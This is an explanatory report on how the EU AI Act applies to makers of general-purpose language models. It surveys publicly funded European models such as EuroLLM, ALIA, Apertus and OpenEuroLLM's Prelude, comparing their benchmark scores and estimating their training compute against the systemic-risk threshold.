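# European public language models and the EU's capacity to evaluate them

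## What does the AI Act ask of the maker of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and most of the best-known models come from American companies. European governments and the European Union also fund some of their own. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM are multilingual projects with EU funding, ALIA is a family of models from Spain, and Apertus comes from Switzerland. Here, a public model is one funded mainly with public money or trained mainly on public supercomputers.

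The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, generally applies to anyone who offers a language model in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, amended it in July 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the part that covers language models since 2 August 2026. A maker's obligations under that part depend largely on whether the model is open source and whether it counts as a "model with systemic risk", roughly one whose capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale.

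### How developers train a model

A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that together determine how it predicts a given text will continue. Current models have billions of them. Before training, developers collect a large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are too. Training software compares each prediction with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can write grammatical text and working program code and reproduce many facts, although nobody entered any of this by hand.

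A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, each counted as one FLOP. It rises with the number of parameters and tokens, so large models need supercomputers or very large data centres. EU regulators use training compute as a rough proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure.

After this long first stage, a model is still a poor assistant. It may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers or dangerous requests paired with refusals. Anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune the model again, whether a ministry adapting it to tax law or a malicious user removing its refusals. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who fine-tune somebody else's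 model take on the duties of its maker only in exceptional cases.

Outsiders' access to a model's parameters depends on how the maker releases the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code.

A government might want its own language model to serve languages such as Latvian or Basque. Far less text is available in these than in English, and a small market may give companies little reason to make up the difference. A government might also want to avoid building its services on a foreign company's model, which would make it dependent on that company's prices and terms, and to some degree on the politics of the company's home country. Downloading a commercial open-weight model would solve most of the supply problem, but someone else would still have chosen the training data and might not have published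 them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* describes the Commission as "pushing hard on tech sovereignty". "Tech sovereignty" is also part of the job title of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who spoke for the start of enforcement.

### Who counts as a provider

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the component inside it. Some duties apply only to systems. For example, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a public body that puts a chatbot online must normally tell users that they are dealing with a machine. This duty applies whether the body built the underlying model or bought it.

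The AI Act's central term for models is "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63), as quoted by the European Commission, defines this as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. A modern language model easily fits this definition, but a small experimental one may not, so the Commission's guidelines add a threshold for training compute. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^23 FLOP.

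The duties fall on the provider. The amended law, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A public authority that gives its model away is therefore still a provider.

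Two exclusions could still matter to public developers. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Neither seems to help much when a university publishes a model for anyone to use, including commercial users, though "sole purpose" is open to some interpretation.

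### The duties of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, taken from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model.

The provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models) or a national authority on request. It must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and include the evaluation results. The provider does not have to publish this documentation.

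The provider must give a second set of information to downstream firms that want to build the model into their own products. These firms need enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The provider may protect its trade secrets when sharing this information.

The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. In particular, the policy must cover how the provider detects and respects such reservations.

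The fourth duty is to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office.

None of the four obligations requires a provider to find out whether its model is dangerous. The technical documentation shows regulators any testing that was done, but Article 53 sets no safety standard for the model. Article 53(3) also requires the provider to cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities as necessary.

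### What an open-source model escapes

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties. To qualify, a model must have a free licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The provider does not have to publish the training data or the code, so an open-weight model can qualify without being fully open. On the wording of the paragraph, however, an open-weight model would not qualify if its licence forbade modification.

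The exemption ends once a model counts as one with systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for downstream firms, Art. 53(1)(b) | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Training-data summary, Art. 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
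| Cooperation with authorities, Art. 53(3) | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, Art. 55 | Not required | Applies |

A public developer that wants its model widely used will often meet these conditions anyway. Below the systemic-risk line, the maker of a closed commercial model has to keep its evaluation results ready for the AI Office, while the maker of an open public model of the same size does not. The argument for this exemption is that outsiders can download an open model and test it themselves, but that holds only if somebody has the staff and computers to do so.

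Article 2(12) contains a separate open-source exemption that covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. It has its own exceptions, including the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content.

### What systemic risk adds

According to the legal definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through the products that firms build on the model. Few people could apply this definition to a particular model with confidence, so the Act also presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines for general-purpose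 models. In September 2025 Latham & Watkins counted only a few very powerful models in this class.

Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53, and a provider must also notify the Commission that it has such a model, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes.

The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development. It must track and report serious incidents. The Act defines these for AI systems as including deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,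 breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must also protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission names five kinds of large-scale harm that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, for example when a model helps someone to make a weapon;
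- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system;
- cyber offence, the use of a model to attack computers and networks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour;
- threats to fundamental rights.

The word "including" introduces the list, so a provider cannot treat it as complete.

Evaluation before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. It can fix the next version, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can repair that model or switch it off.

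### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

The Act states most of these obligations in a sentence or two, and the Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, and a provider can sign only some of its three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties in Article 53. The safety and security chapter, which is much longer, applies only to models with systemic risk.

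artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives an idea of the detail. Signatories complete a standard form on each model's design, data, compute and energy use, keep it for at least ten years, and answer downstream firms within 14 days. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this part, as they are under the Act. When signatories collect text from the web, they may not get around paywalls, and they must obey robots.txt files, in which website owners state what automated collectors may take.

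For a model with systemic risk, a signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that sets out when it will run evaluations, which levels of risk it will accept and who is responsible. It then builds risk scenarios, tests the model against them and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The signatory itself judges whether the risk is acceptable with a margin for error, and it may go ahead only if it is. It must send the AI Office a report before release. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safety restrictions, unless a comparably safe model is already available to them.

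In the recitals to the AI Omnibus, the European Union states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve codes by a binding implementing act and leaving only a published assessment of whether a code is adequate. Latham & Watkins's 2025 statement that the Commission's endorsement had given the Code "general validity" is therefore out of date. Under Article 53(4), compliance with a harmonised European standard does grant a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Until such a standard exists, providers may still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. Those who do not must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. A signatory can still be fined, though the AI Office will take its commitments into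 account when it sets the amount.

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, rather than a separate agency. Under Article 3(47), a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Office supervises general-purpose models and also promotes European AI. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

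### When the duties apply

Both tiers of duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that day. The AI Office could not enforce them for the first year, which it spent collecting information from providers and talking to them about compliance. Its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

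The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not move these dates. It did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56), it changed only the paragraph on codes of practice. Articles 53 and 55 and the open-source exemption remain as the legislators passed them in 2024.

The cut-off applies to each model separately. A public body that released one model in 2024 and another in 2026 is already required to publish a training-data summary for the second, but has until August 2027 to publish one for the first.

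## Which language models does public money pay for in Europe?

The four main public projects are OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM, Spain's ALIA and Switzerland's Apertus. Each has released at least one model for anyone to download, and each trains on public supercomputers. The projects in the EU mostly use the machines of EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers and share time on them. Projects measure that time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training.

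### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM has the largest stated budget of the four. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts it at €37.4 million for 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, with funding from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, the Finnish AI laboratory of the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists the AI companies Aleph Alpha and LightOn among the partners, along with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), which builds ALIA.

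The consortium spent its first year mostly on preparation. According to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), it catalogued training data and trained a range of small models with 2 billion parameters each to find out how much of each language a training set should contain. It also worked with EuroLLM to produce artificial training text for languages with too little real text. A team at the research centre AI Sweden did part of this by translating good English texts into languages such as Swedish, Icelandic and Hungarian.

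In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. In March 2026 Hajič still named computing power for the final models as a significant challenge. The project then planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters "by next summer" and a larger one after it, while AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) gave autumn as the date for the first models.

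The first model, Prelude 9B, has 9.1 billion parameters, slightly more than planned. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. The Czech technology news site Lupa.cz describes the release in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. The consortium has published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, even commercially. It is also releasing the training data, code and evaluation results.

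Prelude is a base model, which means it has completed the long first stage of training but has not been fine-tuned. In a statement quoted by Lupa.cz, the consortium warned that Prelude cannot hold a conversation, never refuses a request and should not be used as a chatbot without further work. The consortium promised a fine-tuned version within weeks. The flagship models for all official EU languages, the main reason it was granted computing time, were still to come.

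English, program code and mathematics make up about 80 percent of Prelude's training tokens, according to the model card OpenEuroLLM published during training. The other fifth covers the project's 36 target languages (35 according to the Czech site Lupa.cz). Lupa.cz also reports that Prelude can take in up to 256,000 tokens of text at once (its context window), but it probably confused this figure with the vocabulary size. The model card lists a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and training sequences of only 4,096 tokens.

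### EuroLLM

EuroLLM has less computing time than OpenEuroLLM but is further along. Its developers work at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the University of Edinburgh, Université Paris-Saclay, Sorbonne Université and several companies. They released a model with 1.7 billion parameters in 2024 and one with 9 billion that December. Unbabel's *Europe steps up its game to boost AI sovereignty with launch of 'EuroLLM'* (2024) names MareNostrum 5 as the supercomputer used for training.

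EuroLLM's current flagship has 22 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. It covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Catalan, Ukrainian, Arabic and Chinese. With the technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the developers released base and fine-tuned versions of the model, an improved 9B model, their multilingual web data and their code. The original 9B model was released before the AI Act's cut-off of August 2025, and the 2026 models came after it.

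EuroLLM draws on several public budgets. Its developers credit the EU research programme Horizon Europe, the European Research Council and Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan with funding, and EuroHPC with three grants of computing time. A further 2 million GPU-hours on the Jupiter supercomputer, starting in 2026, are meant for adding speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

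### ALIA

ALIA is a government project that Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced in January 2025. BSC's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) describes it as entirely publicly funded. BSC does the technical work, and the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence oversees funding and policy. The development phase cost about €10 million, from the national budget and EU regional funds, according to *Case Study on ALIA* (2026) by OSOR, the European Commission's open-source observatory. OSOR wrote the case study after interviewing the secretariat.

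The main model, ALIA-40b, has 40 billion parameters. According to BSC's *ALIA-40b Model Card*, BSC trained it on 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages and 92 programming languages. BSC halved the share of English and code in the training data and doubled that of Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Training used up to 2,048 GPUs of MareNostrum 5. The smaller Salamandra models run on less powerful hardware.

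ALIA's models and training scripts are under Apache 2.0, but the training texts come under many licences. Anyone who wants the document that lists them has to e-mail BSC.

The number in the name of BSC's fine-tuned version, *ALIA 40b instruct 2606*, suggests that it dates from June 2026. According to the copy of its model card at FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, BSC concentrated on Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and English for this version. BSC does not guarantee performance in the rest of the 35 languages that the base model covers. The card also says that the model is the product of an experimental research project and is provided "as-is", with no warranty that it is fit for commercial use or complies with regulation. ALIA's present phase ran until the end of June 2026, and OSOR reported that the government was still defining the next one.

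ALIA and EuroLLM both depend on foreign models for part of their fine-tuning. BSC used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to generate many of its example conversations and to grade candidate answers. The EuroLLM team collected answers from several open models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and kept the best ones. Some of the fine-tuning data therefore came from the models of companies whose own training data is largely undisclosed.

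### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. They released the first version in September 2025, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the developers also publish the training data and code.

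Apertus's training data contains more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects, and around 40 percent of it is not in English, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, published by the Swiss broadcaster's news service Swissinfo. A language's presence in the data does not prove that the model writes it well.

CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Its developers continued training the first version, using 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion more for the large one, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, the project's official deployer outside Switzerland. Apertus can now interpret images, work through a problem before answering, and take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Public AI expects Apertus 2 "in months, not years",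 and the project's roadmap schedules it for 2027.

Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that there is some debate over this allocation.

### Smaller and borderline projects

National projects also exist in Poland (PLLuM), France (Luciole) and the Netherlands (GPT-NL). In Latvia, a company, Tilde, built TildeOpen, training it on LUMI for about 1.5 million GPU-hours. The developers' paper, *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), criticises EuroLLM for giving about half of its training data to English and only 9 percent to all the smaller European languages together. Tilde repeats text in small languages up to two and a half times. It gives languages roughly equal shares at the start and end of training, and uses the larger supply of text in big languages in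 the middle.

A Portuguese consortium of universities and research institutions built Amalia with €5.5 million in EU recovery funds, according to The News' *Portugal debuts first open-source AI model as Europe pushes for tech sovereignty*. A German research consortium released Soofi S in July 2026, but trained it on Deutsche Telekom's cloud rather than a public machine.

| Model | Built by | Parameters | Languages | Trained on |
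|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | 20 European organisations | 9 billion | 36 | Leonardo |
| EuroLLM | Universities and companies in several countries | 1.7, 9 and 22 billion | 35 | EuroHPC machines |
| ALIA-40b | BSC, for the Spanish government | 40 billion | 35 | MareNostrum 5 |
| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | 8 and 70 billion | Over 1,800 in the data | Alps |
| TildeOpen | Tilde, Latvia | 30 billion | 34 | LUMI |
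| Soofi S | German research consortium | 32 billion | Strong focus on German | Deutsche Telekom's cloud |

Public money can also support a private company's model through computing time on public supercomputers. The French cloud company OVHcloud trained its Olala mini on three such machines, and Alliancy's *OVHcloud entraîne Olala mini, son premier LLM maison, et vise l'IA agentique souveraine* values that computing time at €7 million. The search engine Qwant already uses the model.

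### How capable the models are

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The EuroLLM team tested its own model and a range of other models on the same benchmarks. The table's scores for EuroLLM therefore come from its own developers, while those for Apertus come from another team. GPQA contains very hard science questions, MATH-500 contains school and early university mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains small programming tasks. MMLU-ProX tests general knowledge and WMT24++ tests translation, both here in official EU languages. Higher scores are better.

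| Fine-tuned model | GPQA | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MMLU-ProX | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 26.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| Apertus-70B, first version | 21.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 37.8 | 76.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (US, fully open) | 36.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 58.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B (France, open-weight) | 47.5 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 65.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google, open-weight) | 47.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 84.0 |
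| Qwen-3-30B-A3B (Alibaba, open-weight) | 58.6 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 82.2 |

EuroLLM-22B matches the best models in this comparison on translation but trails the open-weight models by a wide margin on everything else. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would earn about 25 points, and neither European public model scores noticeably higher. *EuroLLM-22B*, the developers' own paper, acknowledges that their models trail the best open-weight ones overall.

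Three large language models graded every task except translation. One of them was a Qwen model, which might have graded other Qwen models too generously. On the other hand, every model had to answer without a reasoning phase, which probably lowered Qwen's scores more than EuroLLM's. Neither effect seems likely to explain a 35-point gap in mathematics.

Openness may explain part of the gap, but language coverage and fine-tuning seem to matter at least as much. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that truly open developers probably cannot use some data, and that this affects performance. But OLMo, an American model that is also fully open, is far ahead of both European models in mathematics and programming. It is worse than they are at translation because its developers gave priority to English.

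The EuroLLM team raised its 22B model's programming score from 43.1 to 53.9 with a new fine-tuning recipe on a similar base model. The fine-tuned Apertus-70B scores lower than EuroLLM-22B on most tests, but its base model scores higher than EuroLLM's, so Apertus may have been more capable than its first fine-tuned version showed.

Bergmanis and colleagues provide an outside comparison for ALIA, though they tested only base models. ALIA-40b scored 60.7 percent on translated general-knowledge questions and 62.7 percent on national school exams in their original languages. Google's Gemma 2, a smaller model from 2024, scored 69.3 and 71.2 percent. TildeOpen did best on grammar and reading comprehension, and for some smaller languages human reviewers found up to ten times fewer language errors in its texts than in Gemma 2's. Someone reading a tax office letter in Latvian would probably notice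 that difference sooner than a few points on an exam.

These comparisons tend to favour the teams that run them. EuroLLM is the strongest fully open European model in its own team's tests, TildeOpen beats EuroLLM and ALIA in Tilde's, and Soofi S beats Apertus-70B in the German consortium's. *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that after the model's release, outsiders searched its published training data and found reworded GPQA test questions. They could not have found the error if the training data had been secret. The data software had classified the test questions as practice material because of a misleading label. The consortium dropped GPQA and recalculated its results, and the ranking stayed the same.

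Bergmanis and colleagues point out that translated tests keep their American content and often read like translations. The Commission's translation department has responded to these problems with EU MMLU, for which professional translators and students translated more than 1,000 questions without starting from a machine translation. The first release covers 16 official EU languages, according to the language-industry publication Slator.

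### The distance from commercial models

None of these comparisons includes a leading commercial model of 2026. The open-weight rivals in the EuroLLM table date from 2025, so the gap with today's best models must be larger than the gap in the table. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds products with Apertus, told Ibrahim that he estimated the first version of Apertus was around two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's estimate, but he has no obvious reason to understate the model's performance.

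Version 1.5 of Apertus has narrowed the gap, according to two companies that tested it. Artificialy sees significant progress in translation, image understanding and reasoning, but finds that Apertus still trails other open-weight models as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks on its own. The Zurich agency Liip found that it follows instructions better and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. However, it still falls short on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. The developers had not published benchmark results for version 1.5 when it was released.

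ALIA's model card similarly warns against relying on the model for advanced mathematics or unchecked program code, and rules out using it as an autonomous agent. OSOR also states that ALIA does not yet match the largest commercial models, and lists "managing expectations" among its challenges.

Most of the makers do not claim to compete with the most capable models of the day, known as frontier models. Imanol Schlag, one of Apertus's three leaders, says in the CSCS announcement that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", and describes the aim as transparent AI that organisations can trust and build on. ALIA's stated purposes are to provide public AI resources and to promote the languages of Spain. OpenEuroLLM aims to make its models open, compliant with EU rules and linguistically diverse, though it also promises that they will perform well.

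In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, which commissioner Henna Virkkunen said would show that Europe "can match the best" (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*).

### Use in public services

The clearest example of a public model in government work is in the Swiss canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus for in-house translation so officials can translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The cantonal migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. Translation is the one skill in which public models come close to the best models, and for sensitive documents, local control is worth a small loss of quality.

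Spain has more projects, but many are still trials. According to OSOR, the government programme GobTechLab is identifying and testing about 19 possible uses. The tax administration is exploring tools built on ALIA for its internal work and for helping taxpayers. Cardiomentor adapts ALIA to help family doctors detect heart failure early. Some municipalities have ALIA-based assistants that guide residents through procedures and simplify official language.

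Portugal's first plans for Amalia include a museum guide, a lesson-planning assistant, a digital assistant for public services and decision-support tools for the navy. In Zurich, Liip tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, but had not used the model in any client project by September 2026.

Download figures are only a rough guide to how widely a model is used. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, yet Lavrovsky knew of only about 70 deployments outside the project, along with more than a hundred adapted versions. A developer may download the same model many times, and someone who runs it on a private server does not have to tell its makers.

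## How close do today's public models come to the systemic-risk line?

None of the public models described so far reaches 10^25 FLOP, the training compute above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The large Apertus 1.5 model comes nearest, at about 71 percent of that threshold. ALIA-40b reaches about 22 percent, and the others stay below 10 percent. Most developers publish no FLOP figure, but the parameter and token counts they do publish are enough for a fair estimate.

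### Estimating training compute

For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula appears in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the Act. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

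A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion tokens in the formula. The formula also assumes that a model uses all its parameters for each token. Some newer models use only a fraction of them, and for those only the active parameters count.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of GPUs by the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves, and the Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples. Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 percent.

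### What counts towards the total

For the 10^25 line, the Commission wants providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the long first stage of training, any later training by the same provider, and fine-tuning. It treats everything a provider does after starting the first large training run as work on the same model, so the total for a new version includes the compute used for the version it continues from, and the count restarts at zero if the new version is trained from scratch.

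The compute used to generate synthetic training data, meaning text written by another model, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded text, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Synthetic data rarely adds much, because generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction. A model with 70 billion parameters could generate a trillion tokens using about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.4 percent of the line.

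Providers may leave out safety testing and other evaluations, failed experiments, and exploratory research that produced only knowledge. OpenEuroLLM's many small test models presumably count as such exploratory research. Providers may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

Different rules apply to outsiders who modify a model. According to the European Commission, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the first Apertus 70B, that would mean training all its parameters on about 5 trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

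### The lower line

The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it to 10^23, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because several of its reference models were research models from academic groups or non-profits, which it decided did not represent the models the Act should cover. The change therefore helps small university projects in particular.

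EuroLLM's smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, probably falls below the compute line for general-purpose models. If its developers trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, as they did the larger versions, training took around 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The line is only indicative, however. An unusually versatile model below it can still count as general-purpose, while a model that can only transcribe speech does not, however much compute its training used.

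### Apertus 70B

The developers trained the first Apertus 70B on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). Version 1.5 continues that training, and swiss-ai's model card, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, gives a new total of 17 trillion tokens for the 70B model, or about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A model of this size would cross the line at about 23.8 trillion tokens, 6.8 trillion more than Apertus 1.5 has been trained on.

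The developers, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), give a slightly higher figure for the first version in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. They calculated it with a short program that adds up the operations in each part of the model. Most of the 7 percent difference comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in its input, which the simple formula leaves out. If each of the 2 trillion new tokens took as much compute as each earlier one, version 1.5 used about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 76 percent of the line, and would cross it at about 22.3 trillion training tokens in total.

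Even this estimate may be a little low, because the program assumes training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and attention takes more compute per token in longer sequences. By the same method, a token in a sequence of 262,144 tokens, the maximum for Apertus 1.5, takes about five and a half times as much compute as one in a short sequence. To reach the line, the developers would have had to train on more than half of the new tokens at full length. This is unlikely, because developers normally use long sequences for only a small part of training.

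Fine-tuning would not plausibly close the gap either, because the remaining 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP is slightly more than ALIA-40b's entire first stage of training used. But raising the 7.6 × 10^24 estimate for Apertus by 30 percent, the largest error the Commission tolerates, would bring it to just under 10^25. The Apertus team therefore has good reason to count carefully, while the other teams could underestimate their compute by a factor of four and still be below the threshold.

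### The other public models

The table applies the simple formula to each model's first stage of training, including continued training for Apertus 1.5.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Would cross at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, large | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% | 23.8 trillion tokens |
| Apertus, first version, large | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 23.8 trillion tokens |
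| ALIA-40b | 40 billion | 9.37 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 42 trillion tokens |
| Apertus 1.5, small | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 9% | 208 trillion tokens |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5% | 183 trillion tokens |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5% | 74 trillion tokens |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 4% | 56 trillion tokens |
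| EuroLLM-9B | 9.2 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2% | 182 trillion tokens |
| *For comparison:* GPT-4 | Not published | Not published | About 2 × 10^25 | 200% | Already above |
| *For comparison:* Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | – | About 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | Already above |

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so the figure in the table is an outside estimate. The figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B comes from the Austrian regulator RTR, as reported in the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. More than three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the public European model trained with the most compute has used a little over a third of GPT-4's estimated total.

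Ranking the models by parameter count would give a misleading picture of their training compute. TildeOpen has more than three times as many parameters as Prelude but used less compute, because Tilde trained it on a fifth as many tokens. One of the Commission's anonymous reference models has only a billion parameters but used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than EuroLLM-22B.

Fine-tuning would raise the figures in the table slightly. *EuroLLM-22B* gives enough detail to set an upper limit on the increase for that model: 10.6 million examples, five passes through them and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens per example. Even if every example had been that long, which is certainly false, the model's total would be only about a tenth of the line.

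### OpenEuroLLM's computing grant

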